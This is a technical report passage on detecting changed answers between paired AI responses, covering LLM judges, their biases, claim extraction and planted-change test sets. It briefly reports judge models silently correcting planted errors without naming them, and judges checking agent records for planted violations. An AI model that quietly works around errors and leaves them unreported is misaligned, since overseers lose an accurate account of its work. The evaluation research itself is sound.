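The judge apparently treated facts missing from the reference summary as errors, even when the article supported them. On questions with a single correct answer, the reference raised balanced accuracy to 0.919, compared with 0.852 for the supporting text.

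The judge can work from excerpts of the source. Given only the three source sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the text, it still found 98% of the errors it had found with the full source, although false positives rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. In a separate test, an unrelated source of similar length raised false positives from 12.4 to 20.9. Stating the requirements explicitly removed more false positives than any other input.

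These experiments tested whether judges find errors, which is a different task from detecting changed answers. To detect a change, a judge needs the request, every constraint that counts, the definition of a change and both complete responses. It doesn't have to determine whether the defects in version 4.2 are really minor. If the prompt omits a 200-word limit, the judge can't tell that a 190-word response meets it and a 260-word response doesn't. Shortening the background is reasonable, but shortening the responses could remove the sentence that changes the answer. A reference answer is unnecessary and might turn the comparison into grading.

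Including the request may also make the judge flag more correct answers. In one test, a judge without the source flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question and 20% when it did not. Kumar and colleagues suggest that seeing the question led the judge to rely on its own belief about the answer, though the prompts also differed in wording. The prompt should therefore include an instruction not to assess which response is correct.

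### Position and length bias

Judges that must choose the better of two responses often favor one because of its position. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared 1,200 pairs in both orders. They picked the same position both times, and so reversed their verdict, in 24% to 53% of pairs. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports 55.6% for GPT-5.2 on one set of long texts. Some judges show much less position bias. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the first response was only 0.2 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19.2 points for Qwen3-8B.

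*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) links inconsistent verdicts to similarity between the two responses, which makes a forced choice between near-identical memos a particularly bad test. Evaluators can instead ask whether the answers differ, allow "same" as a reply, run both orders and accept only verdicts that match. Tannenbaum's 91.7% agreement suggests that verdicts on this kind of question are fairly stable. Direct comparison in *PersEvalBench* reached 90.5% consistency across orders even though it asked for a preference, so the clear contrast between those responses probably helped too.

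A pair that gets "same" in one order and "different" in the other counts as a disagreement, and leaving it out makes the judge look more consistent than it is. Some disagreements are ordinary variation between runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measures this variation by repeating the comparison in the same order. Its flip rate is one minus the share of the most common verdict, so if 7 of 10 repeats return "different", the flip rate is 0.3.

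Swapping the responses doesn't help with a bias towards differences in a particular part of the text. Aksoy and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Gemma 4 lowered their similarity scores by up to 5 or 6 points more for changes in the first half of a document than in the second. The release memo's recommendation is at the end, so the judge should find and quote it before comparing the responses. For Gemma, removing the descriptions of score ranges from the prompt reduced the bias from 6.0 points to 0.9 when the change was a negation. A yes-or-no question has no score ranges, but its effect on the bias needs testing.

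Differences in length can also mislead the judge. Karp and colleagues report that their automated examiner overvalued verbosity. *Reliability without Validity* measures length bias as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. For a judge that looks for changed answers, this calculation works best on pairs of repeated baseline responses that human readers have marked as having the same answer. If the judge reports more changes when the lengths differ, it is probably treating extra detail as a change in the answer. The usual countermeasure is a rule like Tannenbaum's, which excludes differences in detail, but there is little direct evidence of how well judges follow it. Blind extraction from a fixed list leaves less room for length to affect the verdict.

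### When several judges make the same mistake

If two judges each miss 10% of changed answers, and their misses are independent, they both miss only 1% of changed answers. If the second judge misses half of the changed answers that the first one misses, they both miss 5%.

Judges from different companies may still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors if they came from the same developer or were individually accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as those from the same provider, and proposed giving less weight to agreement between judges with similar errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of judge shared errors.

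The evidence is mixed on whether judges miss more errors in answers written by the same model. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tried to induce models to make false claims and tested whether judges flagged the answers containing those claims. Judges that were the same model as the writer flagged these answers only 0.5 percentage points less often than other judges did (95% interval from 2.7 points less to 1.7 more).

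Requiring two judges to agree reduces false alarms, but it misses real differences that only one judge detects. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), two judges from different model families checked whether answers included critical information, without being told the experimental condition. They agreed on 82% of 39,195 decisions about whether an item was present, and the study counted an item as missing only if both judges marked it missing.

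The best countermeasure is to have people label a random sample of pairs, including pairs that every judge called the same. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) shows why agreement between judges can't replace human labels. Five judges looked for made-up statements in the answers of two dental coaching models, and the share of answers they flagged ranged from 3.5% to 39%. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest rate, and 68% of its flags were confirmed by at least one other judge. The study could not establish whether the rest were false alarms or real errors that the other judges had missed.

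### Silent corrections and invented differences

A model may work around an error in a text without mentioning it. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), models played court judges who received an argument with a planted error along with the correct record. They adopted the error in 2.9% of 3,832 rulings, but with the ordinary prompt they named and rejected it in only 9%. Telling them they were obliged to do so raised this to 25%. The rate rose from 53% to 84% for Claude Opus 5 but barely changed for some other models.

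Avoiding the error improves a ruling, but in a comparison it could hide a real change. Suppose a memo calls both defects major and then says, "The team should now release version 4.2." A judge might assume "now" is a typo for "not" and record "do not release". The judge should be instructed to take each response as written and to quote any contradiction. The court experiment suggests that this will help with some models but won't be enough with others.

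A judge can also make the opposite error and report a difference that isn't there. *DiffSpot* (2026), which tests models on pairs of web page screenshots, found that telling them a change has occurred leads them to invent differences between identical images. Its prompt therefore says only that a change "may have been made" and provides a reply for finding none. Pairs of identical texts are a useful check for this error. Aksoy and colleagues found that, with the prompts asking for a similarity score, Gemma gave identical documents a score of 100 in over 99% of cases.

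Requiring the judge to cite or quote specific sentences provides a further check. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the source sentences and required a citation for each complaint, false positives fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while the share of errors found fell by only 0.5 points. *Nothing to See Here* (2026), a study of traces that revisions leave in documents, recorded a positive verdict as unresolved if the quoted sentence could not be found in the document. Counting these verdicts as negative instead changed the overall effects by at most 1.2 points.

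A judge model can quote accurately and still reach a wrong conclusion. Liu and colleagues examined 173 judgments in which a judge mistook one kind of error for its opposite, and every explanation cited real evidence from the conversation. Quotations mainly make a verdict quick to check, and a person still has to read a sample of them.

### A judge instruction

The instruction below refers to an attached definition. For the release memo, this is the complete rule given earlier, but other tasks need their own. The judge should receive the request, its constraints and both full memos, once with each memo first. A program then checks that every quotation appears in the right memo, and a person reads the pairs with missing quotations or conflicting results. The same batch should include identical memos and repeated baseline memos, without identifying labels.

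> You will see a request and two responses, A and B. Decide whether a reader who followed A would do or believe something different, on the question asked, from a reader who followed B.
>
> 1. Read both responses to the end. From each, copy word for word the passage that gives its answer. If it refuses, asks a question or does not commit, copy the passage that shows this.
> 2. For each response, record one verdict from the list in the attached definition, plus any conditions and other details the definition asks for.
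> 3. Record whether each response meets each explicit constraint in the request.
> 4. Take each response as written. Do not correct apparent mistakes. If a response contradicts itself, copy both passages.
> 5. Ignore differences in wording, order, length, tone and amount of detail. Do not decide which response is better or whether either is correct.
> 6. Apply the attached definition of a changed answer, including its tolerances. Reply "same", "different" or "cannot tell".
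> 7. If you reply "different", give one exact quotation from A and one from B that together show the difference, and state in one sentence what the reader would do or believe differently. If you cannot supply both quotations, reply "cannot tell".

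## Extracting and comparing claims

A judge that reads two whole memos can overlook a reversal among hundreds of matching words. Breaking the responses into claims gives it much less to read at a time and produces a list of differences that a person can check. The procedure has five steps:

1. Split each response into claims that make sense on their own.
2. Align the two lists by finding, for each claim, the claims in the other list on the same point.
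3. Label each pair equivalent, contradictory or different.
4. List the claims in either response that have no partner.
5. Mark which differences bear on the answer, using the written definition of a change.

Two claims are *equivalent* if each follows from the other. They are *contradictory* if they can't both be true or, for recommendations, if nobody could follow both. Any other pair on the same point is *different*, for example when only one claim includes a condition. These are the results for the end of the release memo:

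| Original | Reworded | Label | Reversed | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two defects remain open | We still have a couple of known bugs | equivalent | Two defects remain open | equivalent |
| Both are minor | Neither of them is serious | equivalent | Both are major | contradictory |
| The team should now release version 4.2 | Our advice is to ship 4.2 | equivalent | The team should not release version 4.2 | contradictory |

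Suppose the background yields another 27 claims, each with an equivalent claim in both other versions, so step 4 finds nothing. Under the rule for release memos, only the recommendation affects the answer. The procedure therefore reports a changed answer for the reversed memo but not the reworded one, and it records the change in the defects' severity as a change in reasoning.

### What smaller units gain

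The clearest measurements come from a related task, finding statements in a summary that its source doesn't support. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) built a system for this called HallDetect, which they describe in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*. A language model first splits the summary into claims. HallDetect also cuts the source into pieces of several sizes, from the whole document down to about a sixteenth of it. A smaller model then estimates how likely each piece is to support each claim, and how likely it is to contradict it. The claim's score is

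score = highest probability of support − highest probability of contradiction

If any claim scores zero or less, HallDetect flags the whole summary. Otherwise it flags the summary if the geometric mean of the scores is 0.5 or lower.

In a constructed example, a news report quotes a mayor supporting a light-rail extension, but the summary says she opposed it. The best support for this claim is 0.18 and the strongest contradiction is 0.86, so the score is −0.68. A check of the complete texts could easily miss the error because both are about a council approving the extension.

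Oukelmoun and colleagues used a set of news summaries to compare HallDetect with a single check of each whole summary against its whole article. *Precision* is the share of flagged summaries that contained an error.

| Unit checked | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Whole summary | 51.7% | 83.3% |
| Claims extracted by Gemma 2 | 96.1% | 64.3% |
| Claims extracted by Mistral | 97.0% | 62.7% |
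| Claims extracted by Llama 3.1 | 100.0% | 58.0% |

The gain in sensitivity is large, but so is the increase in false alarms. If half of the summaries contained errors, these figures would mean that the false alarm rate rose from about 10% to between 53% and 72%. Part of the gain may also come from splitting the article rather than the summary, because the whole-summary check split neither.

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared checking individual claims with checking whole sentences. The researchers had five models write biographies and factual texts, sampled ten more responses to each request, and scored every claim or sentence by how well those responses supported it. Low scores should point to factual errors. The best AUROC for claims was between 0.67 and 0.80, depending on the model and dataset,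 while the AUROC for sentences never exceeded 0.716. However, sentences are a harder test because one wrong detail can make a whole sentence wrong.

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) found the opposite with *VeriFact*, a system that checks summaries of hospital stays against patients' records. On summaries written by a language model, VeriFact matched the clinicians' consensus for 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of claims. The comparison favours sentences, because the system retrieved a fixed number of items from the records and a sentence contained about 2.2 times as much information as a claim. The clinicians agreed with each other more often about claims (88.5%) than about sentences (84.7%).

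Smaller units probably help, up to a point. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that the effect of claim size depends on which model checks the claims. Splitting also has no natural stopping point, since a claim that California banned plastic bags contains the claim that California exists. For comparing answers, a sensible unit is the smallest statement that could change what the reader does, together with its conditions.

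### Copying claims word for word

HallDetect's prompt tells the extractor to copy each claim exactly as written, even if it seems wrong or contradictory. This guards against the silent corrections that judge models sometimes make, such as reading "now" as "not" in a memo that calls both defects major but recommends release. If an extractor made that correction, the later steps would report a reversal that isn't in the memo and miss the memo's contradiction. Oukelmoun and colleagues didn't test the prompt without this instruction, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

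A claim copied exactly from the response can be unclear on its own, as with "Both are minor". Oukelmoun and colleagues call this their system's main bottleneck, because pronouns separated from the words they refer to lead to false contradictions. Claimify, the extraction method Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) present in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, addresses this by adding context in square brackets, which would give "Both [open defects] are minor". A program can then check that every word outside the brackets occurs in the response.

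### Extractors that discard the answer

Claimify first selects the sentences with checkable content, then resolves ambiguous wording, and finally splits the sentences into claims. Metropolitansky and Larson compared it with three other extractors on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot, using the same version of GPT-4o for all four.

| Method | Claims that the source supports | Checkable details kept | Uncheckable details left out | Claims with enough context |
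|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |

The last column gives the share of claims that contained enough context for a sound fact-check with Google Search. Claimify has the best overall record for fact-checking, but its high score for leaving out uncheckable details, such as advice, opinions and speculation, is a problem for detecting changed answers. In one of the study's examples, Claimify discarded a recommendation to use public transport instead of renting a car. The study's guidelines for human annotators also excluded refusals and most high-level conclusions. Under those guidelines, 37% of the sentences in the final sample contained no factual claim.

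Other extractors have similar rules. Chung and colleagues counted commands and questions as invalid, and *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), a study of mental health chatbots, uses an extraction prompt that excludes opinions and instructions to the user. These rules make sense for fact-checking, since nobody can look up whether a team should release its software. But they would remove the recommendation from the release memo, and perhaps the severity of the defects, which an extractor could treat as opinion. The original and reversed memos would then have identical lists of claims.

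DnD keeps about 80% of the uncheckable details, so it might do better here despite its lower accuracy. However, the source doesn't support about one in nine of its claims, which would be around three in a list of thirty. It seems safer to use a careful extractor with different instructions and to make the answer a separate required field:

The answer is one verdict from the fixed list, with any condition, date or share of users. The passage is the exact words that give this answer. The claims are all other statements, including advice, opinions and warnings.

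The extractor reads the whole response and must always fill in the answer, because the list of verdicts includes "no commitment" and "refusal". A program compares the two answers directly, and the claims then help explain any difference.

### Finding the matching claim

Once the claims are ready, the main difficulty is finding the pairs. Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, gave 14 open models pairs of news articles or peer reviews on the same subject and asked for all the matching and conflicting statements. They measured performance with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the share of real pairs found. They also tested parts of the task separately. These are the results for the strongest model, Gemma-4-31B:

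| What the model received | F1, matching pairs | F1, conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One pair to label | 89.8% | 87.3% |
| The relevant statements, unpaired | 67.8% | 74.9% |
| Both full texts | 61.1% | 48.6% |

The model could usually recognise a conflict once it had the right pair of claims, but it often failed to find the pair. Of 300 errors the researchers examined, only 5.7% were wrong labels on correct pairs. Training a much smaller model on the task raised its F1 for conflicts from 22.7% to 50.8%, but didn't solve the problem. The absolute figures are somewhat uncertain because language models produced the reference labels, although people agreed with at least 83% of the labels of each type in a sample.

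Newer models have similar trouble with long documents. *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Luna, on finding claims in company filings. No model's F1 exceeded 27.6%, although the models were much better at categorising claims that someone had already found. Two answers to the same request are shorter and more alike than these texts, so the task should be easier, but finding claims is probably still harder than categorising them.

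Embeddings can narrow the search. They tend to place a statement close to its reversal, which hurts detection but helps here, because the two need to be paired. Still, Hossain and Karmaker found that the nearest sentence in the other text was the right partner for only 37% of conflicts, compared with 63% of matches. The right partner was among the five nearest sentences for 80% of conflicts and 92% of matches, so a detector should pass several candidates to the labelling step.

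Another option is to skip alignment and check each claim against the whole of the other response. In Bouchard and colleagues' tests, this method's AUROC was the highest or within 0.01 of the highest in all ten combinations of model and dataset. With 25 claims in each response, it takes 50 checks to cover both directions, compared with 625 for every possible pair of claims, though each check involves a longer text. A reasonable compromise is to use whole-response checks for the background and align only the claims near the answer.

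### Linked claims for human readers

People can also use aligned claims to compare responses themselves. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built *DxHF*, an interface that shows two responses with their claims listed between them. GPT-4 extracts the claims, mostly in the original words. The interface fades claims less relevant to the request and draws links between similar ones, based on their embeddings. Pointing at a claim highlights the claims linked to it and the passages they came from.

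In the main experiment, 160 people each compared ten pairs of responses, five with DxHF and five as plain text, and chose the more helpful response in each pair. Their choices matched the preferences in a public dataset 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it (p = 0.029). Among participants who weren't fully certain of their choices, the gain was 6.4 percentage points. Participants took an average of 18 seconds longer per pair with DxHF.

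A smaller experiment with 36 people removed one feature at a time. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without the links and about 63% without the fading. Each figure comes from 108 choices, so these differences could easily be chance. Participants were also choosing the more helpful response, and the links might matter more for spotting a changed answer. One participant warned that readers might look only at the claims and lose the overall impression of the text. For the release memo, the reader should see the full recommendation first and then use the links to find what else changed.

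### How errors accumulate

Every extra step is another chance to lose a real change. Suppose extraction, alignment and labelling each succeed for 95% of changed answers. If their errors are independent, the share that survives all three is

0.95³ = 0.857, or 86%

If all three stages fail on the same difficult changes, 95% survive. If they always fail on different ones, 85% do.

False alarms accumulate across claims. With 30 pairs and a false alarm rate of 2% for each, the chance of at least one false alarm in an unchanged response is

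1 − 0.98³⁰ = 0.455, or 45%

again assuming independence. As with many significance tests, a small error rate for each comparison becomes a large one overall. Keeping the rate for the whole response at 5% would require a false alarm rate of only 0.17% per pair.

Counting only the differences that affect the answer is more practical. If three of the 30 pairs are relevant to the answer, the chance of a false alarm falls to 1 − 0.98³, or 6%. But marking the relevant pairs adds a fourth stage, and if that also succeeds 95% of the time, the method detects only 81% of real changes. Comparing the separate answer fields avoids most of these stages, although misreading either memo's answer can still create a false difference or hide a real one.

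A stage's overall accuracy may not show how often it makes the most important errors. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) compared two models that labelled parts of claims as true, false or uncertain. When they chose true or false, they were about equally accurate (63% and 65%), but one detected 4% of the false parts and the other 31%. Tests of a claim-based detector should therefore measure each stage's accuracy on reversed claims separately, because most pairs in a typical comparison are equivalent and easy to label.

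### Lost conditions and negations

Some errors come from splitting claims too much. "Release version 4.2 once the login defect is fixed" could become "Release version 4.2" and "The login defect needs a fix". The first claim now matches the original memo's recommendation, so the comparison misses the changed answer. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) points out that after a bad split, the final verdict can be wrong even if every later check is right. The system in *TRUST Agents* (2026) returns the claims with a logical formula, such as "if A, then B", that preserves the connection between them. For a memo, it is simpler to forbid splitting a recommendation from its conditions.

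Splitting claims too little causes the opposite error. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that models tended to accept an unsplit statement when the evidence supported only part of it. A checker might treat "release to all users on Friday" and "release to 10% of users on Friday" as equivalent because the action and the day match. Recording the date and the share of users separately makes the difference explicit.

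Negations are easy to lose when they apply to a list. "Neither the export defect nor the login defect is serious" should give two negative claims, but a poor extractor could return "The login defect is serious". Extracting claims from lists can also produce claims that aren't in the text. Chung and colleagues describe a summary that listed several tests and then several conditions that the tests had ruled out. The extractor paired a heart scan with an infection around the eye, which such a scan can't detect.

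Checking every claim against the passage it came from should catch many of these errors. A judge model seems better suited to this than the smaller models researchers often use to test whether one text supports another. In a sample of 80 claims, Metropolitansky and Larson disagreed with their judge prompt on five and with a smaller model on 12 or 32, depending on how they set up the smaller model.

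### Uneven splits and omissions

Two extractors can divide the same text very differently. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o extracted an average of 22 claims from each article, while five other models averaged between 14 and 16. People also varied in *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak*, where two annotators listed the claims in each of 120 online comments. The comments averaged about three claims each, and the annotators' counts differed by about two.

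Unchanged content can look new when two responses are split into claims unevenly. The Czech and Slovak study aligned its lists with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. If one list has three claims and the other has five, two of the five go unmatched, even if they only repeat details from the other three. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes the same problem when a finely split list is compared with a coarser one. Using the same extractor and prompt for both responses reduces the mismatch, as does allowing one claim to match several. A detector should also check each unmatched claim against the full text of the other response before reporting it as missing.

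Limiting the number of extracted claims can leave some out. HallDetect extracts at most 10, and the prompt in the mental health study allows at most 15. A model that works through the release memo in order would reach either limit before it got to the recommendation. This is another reason to extract the answer separately.

Finding real omissions requires checking each response's claims against the other response. Suppose the baseline memo warns that the update deletes saved passwords and the intervention memo omits this. The longer memo supports every claim in the shorter one, so checking only the shorter memo's claims would find no difference. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) addresses the equivalent problem by also measuring the share of known facts that a text states, because otherwise a very short text can score well while omitting most of them. Whether a missing claim changes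 the answer depends on the written definition of a changed answer. A missing condition for release does change it, while a missing detail about who is on call probably doesn't.

### When the body contradicts the conclusion

An intervention might change the recommendation in a memo's opening summary but not the one at the end. Alignment could then pair the original recommendation with the unchanged one at the end and label them equivalent, while the new recommendation appears only as an unmatched claim.

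To catch this, the detector needs to look for contradictions within each response before comparing the two. The mental health study uses a second prompt to find incompatible facts, causes and times among all the statements in one response. A list of 30 claims contains 435 pairs, so checking each pair separately would take many calls and produce many false alarms. Comparing every claim with the answer field takes only 30 checks and covers the contradictions that matter most. A memo with unresolved conflicting advice then gets the verdict "no commitment", which counts as a changed answer.

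## Testing a detector on planted changes

The 95% success rates in the claim example were assumptions. Measuring a real detector's error rates requires pairs of responses that people have labelled. Finding changed answers in real output is slow, because an intervention may change only a few answers and someone has to read every pair. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which tests whether models can spot false statements, gives similar reasons for planting errors: natural ones are infrequent, unpredictable and costly to annotate.

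### Building the pairs

Real baseline responses to the requests under study are the best starting point, because they have the length, layout and hedging that the detector will have to handle. A person or a model makes one edit that changes the answer and a similar edit that keeps it. For example, they might edit a memo that says, "The team should now release version 4.2 to 10% of users."

| Kind of edit | Changes the answer | Keeps the answer |
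|---|---|---|
| Negation | "should not release" | "should not delay releasing" |
| Number | "to 60% of users" | "to one in ten users" |
| Entity | "version 4.1" | "v4.2" |
| Condition | adds "once the login defect is fixed" | adds "and then watch the error logs" |
| Recommendation | "should postpone" | "should ship" |

The first row includes a harmless "not" to help check whether a detector understands the changed sentence or treats any added "not" as a major change. Aksoy and colleagues point out that they can't tell from their results which of these their judges did, because they always negated a sentence by inserting "not".

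The set also needs fully reworded memos, some that keep the recommendation and some that reverse it. If every edit that reversed the recommendation were small and every harmless edit were large, a detector could get a perfect score by reporting every pair with few differences. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found a milder form of this problem in four public sets of paired responses. A program that used only surface features, such as length and punctuation, reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels, compared with 50% for guessing. Running a similar program on a new test set is a quick way to check for this problem.

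Length and position should vary independently of the edit. Aksoy and colleagues put zero to nine sentences before an altered sentence and zero to nine after it, in all 100 combinations. For memos, three lengths (say 100, 400 and 1,600 tokens) and three positions for the recommendation (beginning, middle and end) may be enough. Both memos in a pair need the same background in the same order, so that they differ only in the planted edit.

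### Checking labels and holding cases back

An editor can be wrong about whether an edit matters. Chen and colleagues had three annotators check 478 edits to scientific claims without knowing which version had been edited. Of the 288 edits meant to change what a claim asserted, 246 passed the check, but only 96 of the 190 meant to preserve it did. Most of the rejected edits in the second group were of two kinds that lengthened the sentence, on which the annotators disagreed too often. One cause was padding such as "as is well known", which adds a new assertion. Edits meant to preserve meaning therefore need as much checking as those meant to change it, or correct detections will be counted as false alarms.

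For memos, the annotators should apply the written definition of a changed answer without seeing the intended label. Pairs they disagree on should form a separate group in the results, because dropping them would make every detector look better than it is.

Researchers should then divide the pairs in two, using one part to choose thresholds and prompts and the other only for the final test. All versions of one baseline response belong in the same part because they share most of their text. Reserving some pairs from a different editor for the final test also helps. *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of false statements in scientific peer reviews, trained detectors on errors planted by one model and tested them on errors planted by two others. F1 for deciding whether a review contained an error changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average, so the detectors had not simply learned the first model's habits.

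### Two published test suites

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library that makes this kind of test for judge models. The library rewrites a response so that the correct verdict flips, and makes versions that should keep the original one: paraphrases, longer and shorter versions, versions with different spacing or indentation, and exact copies. The paper tests GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, all now old models. FORTRESS and HarmBench contain responses to dangerous requests and need a yes-or-no verdict, while PERSUADE contains pupils' essays and needs a grade from 1 to 6. The table gives the average share of verdicts that matched the expected one.

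| Version of the response | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict flipped | 50.0% | 63.3% | not tested |
| Paraphrase | 57.5% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Longer | 65.0% | 76.7% | 42.5% |
| Spacing or indentation (three tests) | 72.5% to 82.5% | 50.0% to 61.7% | 35.0% to 52.5% |
| Exact copy | 83.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |

The flipped responses are the closest test here to a reversed memo, and the judges got only half to two thirds of them right. The other rows are harder to interpret because a judge that disagrees with the expected verdict on the original response will probably fail all the harmless versions too, even if it is stable. On HarmBench, the judges were no less accurate on paraphrases than on exact copies, so there is no sign that paraphrasing itself caused errors, but on FORTRESS their accuracy was 26 points lower on paraphrases. Dev and colleagues started from only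 ten responses per benchmark, which is too few to rank the judges.

The library can also edit records of AI agents at work. In 16 records with a planted violation, three judges each caught 14 and Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet here, caught 11. In 16 records edited to be acceptable, Gemini wrongly reported violations in four and the other judges in one each. People had to correct 14 of the 16 planted violations before the test, mainly because the model that wrote them had safety restrictions. Llama 4 Maverick tied for the best result on these records, at a small fraction of the cost of GPT-4o or Claude.

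*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) avoids human labels by damaging a good response and checking whether the judge prefers the original. The five kinds of damage are cutting off the end, shuffling sentences, altering numbers, removing names, and padding the response with repeated sentences. KC tested one small judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, on ten responses in each of four languages, using two levels of damage and showing each pair in both orders.

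| Language | Preferred the original | Same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 63.0% |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67.0% |
| Arabic | 77.0% | 64.0% |
| Swahili | 66.0% | 48.0% |

The judge also preferred the padded response in 3 of 40 English comparisons and 10 of 40 Hindi ones. The order results are a reason not to rely on a single comparison, even in English. But BabelJudge includes no negations or harmless rewordings, so it measures whether a judge notices damage, and a reversed memo shows no damage. KC also describes nine ways to damage an agent's record, such as a wrong argument or an invented tool call, but gives no results for them.

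### Isolated and consistent reversals

With only "now" changed to "not", the release memo calls both defects minor but advises against release. A reader could tell that something was wrong without seeing the original. If "minor" also becomes "major", the memo makes sense, and a reader can find the change only by comparing the memo with the original. Real interventions will often produce consistent changes like these, because a model writes each sentence to follow from the text before it. A test set with only isolated edits may therefore overstate a detector's sensitivity.

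There is some evidence that judges react to such conflicts. Aksoy and colleagues placed the altered sentence among either its original neighbours or sentences on an unrelated topic, which it could hardly contradict. Similarity scores were higher with the unrelated sentences in 19 of 21 combinations of judge and edit, by up to 9.7 points. However, the judges may have considered a change less important when it was unrelated to the rest of the document.

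By contrast, *Eval-Pair Matrix* found that answers containing a contradiction were harder to catch. A model changed one fact in every source passage that mentioned it, and other models then answered questions from the altered passages. Judges with the original passages flagged the answer in 84.6% of verdicts when it gave only the false value, but in 66.7% when it gave both values. Perhaps the judges excused answers that also contained the correct value. A detector can catch contradictions easily only if it counts them as errors.

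A good test set has isolated and consistent reversals and reports them separately. *Eval-Pair Matrix* used five checks that also suit consistent reversals of memos:

1. The edit is of the intended kind.
2. It changes the answer.
3. The rest of the text agrees with it.
4. No trace of the original answer remains.
5. The original and edited versions contradict each other.

Of the study's 300 edits, 275 passed all five.

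### Planted changes and real ones

Even a consistent edit may not resemble what an intervention does. Steering might add hedges until a recommendation is no longer clear, whereas a planted edit might swap one word. Planted text can also read oddly. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) planted contradictions in scientific papers and had people rate 50 of the contradictions for naturalness, because awkward wording could give them away. Raters gave lower scores for how well the passage flowed.

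Wastl and colleagues tested methods for marking differences in meaning, using both artificial documents and real Swiss government pages whose language versions no longer matched. Correlation with human labels was up to 78 points lower on the real pages, where 100 is a perfect correlation. Those pages were also longer, which probably explains part of the gap.

*HalluPeer* had a better result on real errors. A detector trained only on planted errors found all 20 errors that people had identified in 1,161 real reviews, although with only 20 cases its true sensitivity could be as low as 83%. Its false alarm rate was 22.1%. If that rate applies to the other 1,141 reviews, the detector raised about 250 false alarms, and only about 7% of its alarms were correct.

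In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) sort test sets into natural, synthetic and semi-natural. In semi-natural sets, researchers create conditions that lead a model to make errors itself. They argue that a score depends on both the detector and the test set, so it may not carry over to another set. The semi-natural approach is promising for interventions. Researchers could add "Treat any login defect as a reason to delay" to the request for some memos and "Write informally" for others, then have people label the resulting pairs. Because the model writes both texts, a detector can't find the change by picking up on a person's editing habits. The final test should still include a sample of pairs from the intervention under study.

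### Comparing methods on the same cases

Semi-natural pairs also solve a practical problem. Probability-based methods compare a model under two conditions, and a hand-edited memo has no second condition to measure. With an added instruction, all four kinds of method can work on the same cases:

1. Give each method the same labelled pairs and turn its output into a score. This could be the distance between embeddings, the largest drop in log probability, the judge's confidence that the answers differ, or the highest probability of a contradiction between claims about the answer.
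2. On the tuning pairs, set each threshold so that the method reports 5% of the unchanged pairs.
3. On the held-out pairs, compare the sensitivities and check that the false alarm rates are still close to 5%.
4. Record the cost per pair, and compare methods at equal cost. If the claim method takes six model calls, its fair rival is a judge that averages six calls.

Without step 2, the comparison can favour the wrong method. Suppose one judge catches 90% of changes with a 20% false alarm rate, and another catches 75% with a 5% rate. If a stricter threshold lowers the first judge's false alarm rate to 5% but leaves it catching only 65% of changes, the second judge is better at that false alarm rate.

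Chen and colleagues compared seven judges that graded whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence. They chose cut-offs at which at least 90% of harmless edits left the verdict unchanged. On average, the verdict stayed the same for 94.5% of harmless edits, but it changed for only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict for 56.1% of those edits.

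| Edit | Verdict changed |
|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | 44.5% |
| Condition removed | 37.9% |
| Intensifier added | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed | 21.0% |
| Sentence reordered (harmless) | 8.4% |
| Layout changed (harmless) | 2.9% |

The low rates for conditions and hedges matter because an intervention can easily strengthen or weaken a recommendation by changing its conditions or hedges. Judges that look for differences between the two texts may do better than these judges, which only graded claims.

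No published comparison appears to cover embedding, probability-based, judge and claim methods on the same changed and unchanged answers. Existing studies each cover part of this comparison.

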